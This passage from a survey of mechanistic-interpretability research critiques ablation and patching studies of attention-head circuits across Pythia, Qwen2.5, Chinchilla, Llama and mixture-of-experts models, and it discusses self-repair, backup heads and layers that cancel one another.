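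The experiment ranked the heads by importance and removed them one after another until the model's score on a task had fallen by 80%. The indirect-object test used 500 sentences, and the induction test used 200 sequences of random tokens in which one token recurs and the model has to predict what followed it the first time. The factual-recall test drew on 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh ran it once on the facts each model knew and once on the facts that all three models in a family knew. The table gives the number of ablations needed:

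| Model | Heads | Sets of keys and values | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts its family shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 (8 in the text) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
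| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into one or two heads, while multi-head attention spreads them over tens or hundreds. The Qwen2.5 numbers are lower in every column. Whether they support the conclusion depends on what the ablations removed and what else they damaged.

### Breaking a task with one ablation

One ablation disables more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia because groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share a set of keys and values. Venkatesh explains that ablating the shared set disables the whole group, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen2.5 models, compared with one head in Pythia. For the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most important heads, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all share one set.

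This matters most for induction. If those ablations also acted on shared sets, six of them could have silenced up to 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 22 and 28 that Venkatesh removed from the two larger Pythia models. The Qwen2.5 circuits would still be less concentrated if measured as a share of the units that an experimenter can remove separately. Six sets are 11% of those in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5% of those in Qwen2.5-7B, while 22 and 28 heads are 6% and 3% of the heads in the Pythia models.

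A task can also involve more heads than must be ablated to break it, since a circuit of 26 heads can fail when one is removed. The single ablation in the Qwen2.5 models identifies a bottleneck, which may be one part of a circuit of any size. Isolating a circuit includes showing that it does the task without the rest of the model, and Venkatesh did not run the important heads alone.

### Damage to layer 0

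In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the bottleneck for both the indirect-object task and factual recall is in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer depends on layer 0's output, so damage there could impair almost anything the model does. One ablation disables half of layer 0's heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a quarter in Qwen2.5-7B.

Venkatesh's results strongly suggest that the damage is general. Head 6 of layer 0 is named as the most important head in Qwen2.5-1.5B for both tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B the top heads are numbers 1 and 0, which share keys and values. Finding the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary has little in common with recalling the capital of France. A part whose removal ruins performance on both is more likely to supply something the whole model needs than to be the core of two separate circuits.

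As a control, Venkatesh removed a randomly chosen head from the middle layers. This did no harm on the indirect-object task and sometimes raised the score, so zeroing a head's values does not always break the model. But a middle-layer head is a poor comparison for one in layer 0. A better control would remove other heads from layer 0 and measure how well the damaged model still predicts unrelated text. Venkatesh reports no such measurement.

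*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows that task accuracy alone can fail to distinguish a precise ablation from one that damages the model broadly. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories, along with a task in which it had to repeat a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four heads from layer 0 cut accuracy on the code word from 84% to 15%, and removing all 16 heads in the layer cut it to 13%. On ordinary stories, however, the model's prediction loss (lower is better) rose from 1.71 to 1.82 without the four heads and to 3.96 without the whole layer.

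Circuits built from whole heads and MLPs are especially prone to this problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares them with circuits built from neurons and from features. The gap between the damage to a circuit's own task and the damage to other tasks was smallest when the removed circuit was built from whole heads and MLPs.

On the indirect-object task, the ablation pushed the logit difference below zero in the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, so the wrong name received a higher logit than the right one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference fell from 1.37 to −1.03. This reversal does not necessarily show the loss of a specific mechanism, because it also occurred in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of its MLPs. A badly damaged model may simply give a higher logit to whichever name occurs most often.

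The objection about layer 0 does not apply to two of the results. Qwen2.5-0.5B's bottleneck for the indirect-object task is in layer 23, its last, so no later layer depends on it. Venkatesh ranked the induction heads by how strongly they attend to the right position, and in the two larger Qwen2.5 models the high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers. These two results are better evidence than the others that Qwen2.5's circuits are concentrated, although both still depend on how one counts shared heads.

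### Other differences between the two families

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ not only in their attention but also in their training data, training methods and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens). The factual-recall prompts also differed. Pythia models had to complete a sentence, while Qwen2.5 models got a question-and-answer format. Facts were shared only among models of the same family, with 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. When Venkatesh compares 50 ablations with one for the models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the two counts therefore come from different facts in different formats.

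The Pythia results do not show circuits spreading steadily over more heads as models grow. Breaking the indirect-object task took five ablations in the smallest model and three in the largest. Breaking Pythia-6.9B's recall took 93 ablations on the shared facts but only four on the larger set of facts it could recall, and removing layer 16 alone reduced its accuracy on that larger set to zero. Venkatesh interprets the difference between the two sets as a sign that multi-head circuits shift with the difficulty of the facts. The results on the larger set also show that a large multi-head model can have a bottleneck. In Pythia-160M, breaking recall took 135 of a possible 144 ablations, which suggests that no small group of attention heads was responsible for recalling facts.

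Some of the Pythia measurements also conflict with other research. In Venkatesh's test, Pythia-160M did much worse than random guessing on repeated sequences and had no measurable induction circuit. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the same model copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time when five words recurred instead of one. Xu used single repeated tokens, as Venkatesh did, and found two heads in Pythia-160M whose removal cut its accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%. Pythia-160M evidently has induction heads that Venkatesh's prompts or measure failed to detect.

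Xu's results also suggest that induction in multi-head models can depend on few heads. Removing eight heads from Pythia-410M eliminated 97% of its accuracy on the task, and removing three from Pythia-1B eliminated 94%. Venkatesh needed 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B, but measured prediction loss instead of accuracy. Xu's numbers are also fragile, because the models answered correctly only about 4% of the time before any heads were removed. When Xu removed randomly chosen heads from Pythia-1B as a check, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%.

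On the indirect-object task, the models Venkatesh tested had only a weak preference for the right name. Before any ablation, their logit differences ranged from 0.29 to 1.37, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small on the prompts that Wang and colleagues used. In Pythia-160M, 80% damage is a change of only 0.23 in logit difference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four name-mover heads in Pythia-160M, and none of them is among Venkatesh's top five. The two lists need not match, since Venkatesh measured each head's total effect and name movers stand out by their direct effect. But someone with only Venkatesh's list would not recover the known circuit.

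### Inconsistencies and missing replications

The paper is also inconsistent about how many ablations it takes to damage factual recall by 80% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The number is one in the table and in one sentence of the text, but eight in another sentence of the same passage. Venkatesh claims, based on three models, that Qwen2.5 undergoes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where recall collapses from a more distributed circuit into a single bottleneck. The ablation counts support this if the right number is eight. If it is one, all three models broke equally easily, and the only remaining change is in location, from layer 4 to layer 0.

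A second discrepancy concerns the bottleneck itself. The text attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to removing one shared set of keys and values in layer 0, but the caption of the corresponding table attributes it to removing every attention head in that layer. The second result would be much less surprising, since few models could be expected to work without attention in their first layer.

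ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists *Architecture, Not Scale* on its website, but the paper appears to have no published replication or reply as of October 2026. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark offers an indirect comparison. On the indirect-object task, EAP-IG with interpolated inputs scored almost the same on GPT-2 small and on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so the scores show no clear advantage for shared keys and values. However, they barely reflect differences between very small circuits, so they do not refute Venkatesh.

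Venkatesh says a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Such pairs need not be trained from scratch, because Ainslie and colleagues, who introduced grouped-query attention in 2023, converted multi-head models and trained them a little further. Someone could convert a Pythia model this way, give the original the same amount of extra training, and count ablations in both. Each ablation would have to involve the same number of heads, and the count would mean little without measuring each ablated model's loss on ordinary text.

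## Attention-head circuits in models of 70 billion parameters and more

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a model ten times as large as any that Venkatesh or Tigges and colleagues tested. They used multiple-choice questions, which the smaller models in the Chinchilla family could not answer.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting. Each prompt contains a question and four answers labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla with five solved examples in each prompt. They scored the models once on the letter of the right answer and once on its text:

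| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model beat that when scored on the text of the answers but barely did when scored on their letters, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge without being able to match an answer to its label. In a second test, which required no knowledge, the models had to pick which of four options was the same as a given token. Only the largest model did better than chance, while the smaller ones divided their probability evenly among the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a small network.

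"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" examines only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to a multiple-choice question to the letter that labels it, not how the model retrieves the knowledge needed to answer. It covers six subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well, using prompts with no solved examples.

### Finding the parts that write the answer

The residual stream is a sum, so the logits are too, and each part's share can be read off directly. If f(p) is a part's output at the last token of prompt p, its direct contribution to the logits is

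Δ = W_U f(p) / RMS

W_U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. RMS is the root mean square of the final residual stream, by which the model divides before that conversion. Keeping the RMS at its recorded value makes the calculation linear, so one run per prompt gives the direct effect of all 5,200 heads and MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted each component's average contribution to all four letters from its contribution to the correct one. The difference measures how strongly the component favours the correct letter over the others. The subtraction removes components that only make the model answer with a letter.

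Over 128 prompts, 45 parts (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of the model's parts, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. The sum leaves out every part with a negative direct effect on the right letter, so the 80% is not a share of the model's performance.

Lieberum and colleagues then patched the 45 parts one at a time. They inserted a part's activation from a second question into a run on the first question, and measured the change in the logit of the second question's correct letter. This change, the part's total effect, matched its direct effect only loosely. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect despite a small direct one. When the correct answer was B, almost all 45 parts had a negative total effect. They could not explain this, though they suspected that backup behaviour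 in other parts was distorting the results.

Patching all 45 parts together gave a clearer result. The model mostly switched to the second question's answer and recovered "most of the loss and accuracy" of an ordinary run on that question, though the paper gives no percentage for "most". Everything outside the 45 parts was still processing the first question, so these parts evidently have more influence on the choice of letter than the rest of the model.

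Parts near the end of a circuit carry the results of the computation before them, so patching them can deliver a finished answer without showing how the model arrived at it. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that their patching method finds a cross-section of the circuit, not every relevant part. They did not run the 45 parts with the rest of the model ablated or test them for completeness, so they did not isolate a circuit in the sense used here.

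### From the text of an answer to its letter

The most important of the 32 heads are the correct-letter heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Other heads attend about equally to all four labels, or mostly to one letter whichever answer is right. A last group attends to the final few tokens and may amplify information already there. The boundaries between these groups are blurred. Most of the 13 MLPs strongly favour one or two letters when those are right, and have little effect or do some harm when they are not. Chinchilla's accuracy therefore seems to come from a general mechanism mixed with parts that work only for particular letters.

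A correct-letter head cannot determine from the label "B" whether answer B is right, because the label comes before the answer's text and a transformer moves information only forward. Path patching traced the missing information to three heads in layers 19, 24 and 26, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers. These heads attend from the last token to the end of the right answer's text and write information into the residual stream that the correct-letter heads use in their queries. Head 18 in layer 24 is the strongest of the three, which explains its large total effect.

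The correct-letter heads also need information about which letter to output once they attend to a label. Many MLPs at the label positions, mostly after layer 15, supply this information, and different correct-letter heads rely on different MLPs.

Lieberum and colleagues did not trace the circuit any further back. They do not know how the content gatherers find the right answer among the four, so the part of the circuit they describe begins after the model has in effect chosen an answer.

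### Where the explanation stops

To find out what a correct-letter head responds to, Lieberum and colleagues split its query q and key k into an average over 1,024 prompts (μ) and a deviation from that average (δ). The dot product that sets the head's attention then has four terms:

q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

Only the last term carried much information about which letter was right. The three directions in which the deviations varied most captured about 65 to 80% of the variance. The heads worked as well as before when their queries and keys were reduced to these three dimensions. The keys for A, B, C and D sat at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each letter pointed towards its corner.

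One would expect three dimensions, since four equally distinct points need exactly that many. The result shows that the heads do not need the other variation in their queries and keys. It does not show whether a point represents "the letter B" or "the second item in a list", which would lead to different predictions for lists with other labels.

Lieberum and colleagues therefore changed the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were less pronounced. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads barely attended to the numbers. The subspace seems to combine a general feature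 for an item's place in a list with something specific to the letters A to D.

They also wrote short pseudocode for what a correct-letter head does, in which the keys are "item numbers" and the query is the "correct item number". They warn that these names are only a first approximation, and that the details the pseudocode omits probably matter for unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

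The study supports only one of the four claims about scale, the one about location, and only for the last stage of the computation. It cannot show that a large model uses the same algorithm as a small one, because the small Chinchilla models could not do the task. The 45 parts are few, but they are only the output end of a circuit whose full size is unknown. The study's explanation also partly fails when the labels change.

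### Abstract rules in Llama-3-70B

Meta has since given researchers outside the large companies access to the weights of Llama models as big as Chinchilla. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B continues patterns of arbitrary words. Each prompt has two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA (such as "table, river, table") or ABB ("table, river, river"), and a third example without its last word. The model supplied the right word 95% of the time.

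Yang and colleagues propose a three-stage circuit. Heads in early layers convert each word into its role in the pattern, A or B. Heads in middle layers predict the role that comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word with that role in the last example.

To separate roles from words, the experiment used pairs of prompts with the same right answer but different rules, so that the answer has role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Patching a head from one prompt into the other should change nothing if the head carries only the word, since the word is the same in both. If the head carries the role, the model should switch to the other word in the last example. Relatively few heads caused this switch, and they were in the expected layers and at the expected positions.

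The heads also proved necessary. As Yang and colleagues removed more of the highest-scoring heads of each type, the probability of the right word quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to have the same effect. These results average over only 20 prompts.

They also call the heads sufficient, by which they mean that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer in a predictable way. They did not show that the heads can do the task without the rest of the model. They caution that the match with their three-stage account is approximate, because the supposedly abstract roles still contain traces of the particular words.

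At least the first stage does not require a large model. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on a task of this type also developed heads that convert words into roles, and that these heads had some of the same characteristics. In this case, researchers first found the mechanism in a large model and then looked for it in models built for the purpose.

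### Filtering a list

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, examined how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks an item from a list, for example when the prompt lists several objects and then asks for the fruit. Some heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to the matching item. When the researchers copied the query of one such head from a prompt that asked for a fruit into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list, the head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in that second list. The query therefore encodes the criterion of being a fruit rather than a particular item.

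Changing one head was often not enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers trained a mask to select a small set of heads whose queries, patched together, would change it. The set for the basic task had 79 heads, under 2% of the total, and patching their queries produced the expected item 86% of the time.

They then ablated the heads by letting them attend, from the last token, only to a marker at the start of the text. The 512 prompts for each task were ones the model had answered correctly, so its accuracy before ablation was 100%:

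| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without these heads | Accuracy without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| The same, as multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

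The first four tasks clearly depend on these heads, while the last two hardly do, even though they also seem to require finding matching items. Heads selected using types of object also worked well for people's professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%), and hardly at all for rhyming words (4%).

The mechanism also depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. When the question came first, patching the heads had almost no effect. The model can then check each item as it reads it, and Sharma and colleagues found evidence that it marks the matching item and looks for the mark at the end. When they transferred the mark to another item, the model chose that item. The same model can therefore use different circuits for two prompts that mean the same thing. A researcher who tested only prompts with the list first could get excellent results and still miss the second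 mechanism.

In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which use grouped-query attention, one filter head often could not redirect the answer on its own. This appears to conflict with Venkatesh's claim that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into one or two heads. The comparison is loose, since Venkatesh counted the ablations needed to break a task, while Sharma and colleagues selected heads that could change an answer. But Sharma and colleagues patched only queries, so the sharing of keys and values does not distort their count.

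### Belief tracking in models of up to 405 billion parameters

The largest model in these studies is Llama-3.1-405B, which has almost six times as many parameters as Chinchilla. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how it and two smaller models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Some stories also specify who can see whom. The model must say what one of the characters believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character could not have seen it being filled.

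Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models and analysed three that were right more than 80% of the time, both with and without the information about who can see whom. Llama-3-70B scored 92% with it and 95% without, Llama-3.1-405B scored 97% and 88%, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 91% and 96%. Gemma-3-27B has almost twice as many parameters as the Qwen model but scored only 39% and 53%, so size alone does not determine which models can do the task.

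"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" proposes that the models use a mechanism called a lookback. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then stores two copies of this label, one beside the information it may need later and one at the position that will need it. Attention matches the two copies and retrieves the information. To answer a question about Carla's cup, the model uses one lookback to find that the answer is the second drink and another to find that the second drink is coffee.

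The most convincing test patches the residual stream at the last token. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. If the last token already holds the answer, patching in its vector from the second story should produce "tea". If it holds only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

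Both happened in Llama-3-70B, at different depths. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 (of 80) consistently produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to exchange the label for the drink between layers 52 and 56. Further tests placed the labels of the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34, and the combined information at the drinks' positions in layers 33 to 38. A third lookback, in layers 24 to 31, handles sentences about who can see whom, though Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what information it retrieves.

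The researchers repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-405B, again with 80 samples each, and concluded that it uses the same mechanism. They ran these experiments through NDIF, a service for intervening remotely on large open models. Access is therefore less of an obstacle than it was with Chinchilla, as long as the developer has released the model's weights.

The evidence from Llama-3.1-405B is coarser than the evidence from Llama-3-70B. In the 70B model, Prakash and colleagues also found small subspaces of the residual stream that produced the same effects. They skipped this step for the 405B model because of the computation it required, and replaced whole residual vectors instead. Such a vector contains everything the model has computed at that position up to that layer, so replacing it can show when a piece of information is present but not which heads or MLPs put it there. Even in the 70B model,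 they linked the subspaces to particular heads only by comparing them with the heads' weights, without ablating the heads.

This is good evidence that models at three sizes, from 14 to 405 billion parameters, use the same algorithm. It also locates the algorithm's steps by layer and token position, but it does not provide a small subgraph at any of the three sizes.

The account may also be incomplete for longer stories. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that models use an item's position in the order, but may also retrieve the item that appeared alongside the name in the question, or use a pointer directly to the answer. Most of the stories Prakash and colleagues used had only two characters. They found the same lookbacks with three characters in Qwen2.5-14B, but only in stories that did not specify who could see whom, because none of the three models could reliably handle the harder version.

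On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B appeared to go through the same steps in similar layers as on the first dataset, but the information was in significantly different subspaces. A monitor that checked only the first dataset's subspaces could therefore miss the same computation on BigToM.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Chinchilla and the Llama models described here are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. Many of the largest open models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the single MLP, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have isolated a complete circuit in a large mixture-of-experts model.

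Mixture-of-experts models should be easier to search in one respect. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses eight of the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer to process a token, so a researcher studying one token can ignore about 97% of them. But another prompt for the same task may use different experts, and a circuit for the whole task would have to include them all. According to *What Gets Activated* (2026), researchers still lack basic facts about these models, including which experts are active for which types of input and which tokens trigger them.

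Ablation and patching are also harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models, because changing one component can change which experts later layers use. In a Qwen model of this type, suppressing one attention head reduced the router's average probability for the top four experts by 54%, according to *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025). The measured effect of ablating a head may therefore include the effect of using different experts as well as the loss of the head.

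Routing in mixture-of-experts models is a particular problem for gradient methods, because the output can jump when a router replaces one expert with another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured the resulting errors in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They replaced active experts with inactive ones in up to three layers at the last token of multiple-choice questions, then compared the actual change in the logit difference with the change that several methods had predicted.

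They also ran the models on 24 questions with the later layers' choices of experts held fixed. This reduced the average error of a method that uses gradients and second derivatives at five points from 0.055 to 0.0002 in the Qwen model and from 0.12 to 0.001 in the Gemma model. The replacements still had more than 90% of their usual effect on the output, so almost all of the error had come from later layers switching experts. Using 20 points instead of five barely reduced the error. EAP-IG also averages gradients over several points, so it would probably have the same problem.

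These errors affect which parts a researcher would choose to examine. Xu and colleagues used each method to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of experts. In the Qwen model, ordinary attribution patching found 54% of the true top five, and the five-point method found 63%. Their own method, which estimates how later layers will switch experts, found 79%, but it currently takes more computation than running the model with each replacement.

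Theory gives some reason to expect compact circuits in these models. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) shows how a mixture-of-experts transformer can store facts in sparse, task-specific circuits. This does not establish that trained frontier-scale models do so, and the two models that Xu and colleagues tested have only 35 and 26 billion parameters in total.

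## Redundancy and self-repair

Ablating a component shows what it contributed only if the rest of the model behaves as before, and often it does not. Later components can change their output in a way that compensates for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes the ablated component look less important than it was. Several components may also be able to do the same job, so a search for the circuit can find one and miss the others.

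### Backup heads

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which take over when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones, were an early example of self-repair.

Suppose that part A adds 3 to the logit difference and part B adds nothing. When an experimenter removes A, B's contribution rises from 0 to 2, so the logit difference falls by only 1. Removing B alone has no effect, and removing both lowers the logit difference by 3. Someone who ablated one part at a time would conclude that A contributes only 1 rather than 3 and that B is irrelevant.

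A circuit containing only A would be perfectly faithful, because A produces the whole logit difference. But the model keeps two thirds of its logit difference when A is removed, so it can still do the task. Only A and B together pass both tests, even though B is idle when the model runs normally. This helps explain how the 13-head circuit Wang and colleagues tested, which left out the backup heads, could be faithful but incomplete.

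The backup heads may be the same kind of head as the regular name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that, on more general text, some backup heads copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the regular name movers, which come earlier, remove it once they have copied the name. Ablating the regular name movers would therefore leave the cue in place for the backup heads.

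This is an example of what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each improve a running guess at the next token instead of doing one fixed step of a long computation. They also give anecdotal evidence against it, since previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer or MLP at the last token with its output on other prompts. They then compared every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token before and after this ablation.

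McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

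The late MLPs also compensated, in a different way. In a normal run, they often lower the logit of the preferred token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an earlier attention layer stops raising that logit, these MLPs lower it less. In the example with A and B, erasure would mean that B subtracts 2 when A is present and nothing when A is absent. The table compares the resulting logit differences with those for a backup:

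| Role of B | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Erasure | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Removing A causes a drop of 1 in both cases, so an experimenter would have to remove B as well to distinguish the two circuits.

In the middle layers, where both kinds of compensation were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that added 3 would appear to add about 0.9. The paper's 92% figure for layer 23 is the share of variance explained. It measures how closely the compensation followed the size of the direct effect from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss the model recovered.

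Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so self-repair can arise without dropout, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favor networks that still work when damaged.

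### Single heads and normalisation

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on samples of general text, in models that included GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Medium, three Pythia models and Llama-7B. For the smaller models, they used a million tokens. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

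If A and B were heads acting on that logit, removing A would give −1 − (−3) = 2.

In every model, many later-layer heads had some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage comparable to the 70% in Chinchilla, because they would have to divide by direct effects that are often close to zero, which produces extreme values.

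Some of the compensation does not come from other parts doing the head's work. The factor by which a transformer divides the final residual stream, S, is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes after the ablated head,

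Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. With a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, a gap of 10 between two logits would grow by 0.2 through the first term alone. This is a substantial amount, since Rushing and Nanda consider a direct effect above 1 significant in many models.

They checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero. Normalisation is the only possible source of self-repair for heads in this layer, because no other part runs after them.

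Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30%, but they sometimes describe this as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect. They advise treating the figure as a rough indication. In either case, some of the compensation comes from normalisation rather than from a backup head. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

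Small groups of neurons that perform erasure provided another part of the compensation. In Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens. A circuit that included all of them would contain many neurons that are inactive on most prompts.

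Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can still work despite this, because a search only has to determine whether a part matters. A few parts matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate would seldom exclude them. This is reasonable for a part like A, whose removal still causes a loss of 1, but it does not help with B, whose removal causes no loss unless A is also missing. Rushing and Nanda also warn that compensation can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, which most circuit studies use.

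Neither study establishes whether self-repair increases with model size. McGrath and colleagues tested one model, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models from 117 million to 7 billion parameters without reporting a trend. Lieberum and colleagues suspected backup behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model but did not measure it. Both studies of self-repair measured only direct effects on the output, so they reveal little about compensation in the earlier steps of a circuit.

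### Layers that reverse one another

Even when nothing has been ablated, a layer's output may be partly cancelled by the next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each pair of layers adds to the residual stream in seven families of open models. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

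To test whether one layer responds to another, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output in the next layer's input. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it made the next layer add some of it back, mostly in early layers. This resembles self-repair but may be a separate mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second layer almost completely cancelled the first layer's output in some directions and strengthened it in others.

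Researchers found the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which does not have this pattern. The pattern is common in newer models, so a circuit for the same task in a Llama model might need extra connections for the corrections. Size alone does not explain the difference, since OLMo 2 has the pattern at 1 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi models lack it.

### Searching for interchangeable parts

If any one of 20 parts is enough for a task, the model fails only when all 20 are missing. A researcher who knew which 20 they were could remove them all in one run. Testing every subset of the 20 would take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million, for each prompt. In a large model, the researcher would also have to find the 20 among thousands of other parts.

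Denoising is one way to avoid this, since it finds redundant parts that noising misses. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches in both directions. It classifies connections that only denoising finds as interchangeable, and those that only noising finds as jointly necessary. This takes two searches instead of a million runs. However, it would miss a backup like B, which contributes nothing in the clean run, so there is nothing useful to restore.

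McGrath and colleagues' procedure is better suited to finding B. After removing A, an experimenter can measure every later part's direct effect in the same run and see which effects have increased. Removing those parts too and measuring again would reveal further backups, one round at a time. The number of runs would depend on the number of rounds, not the number of subsets. But this works only for parts that write directly to the output.

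### Different circuits that pass the same test

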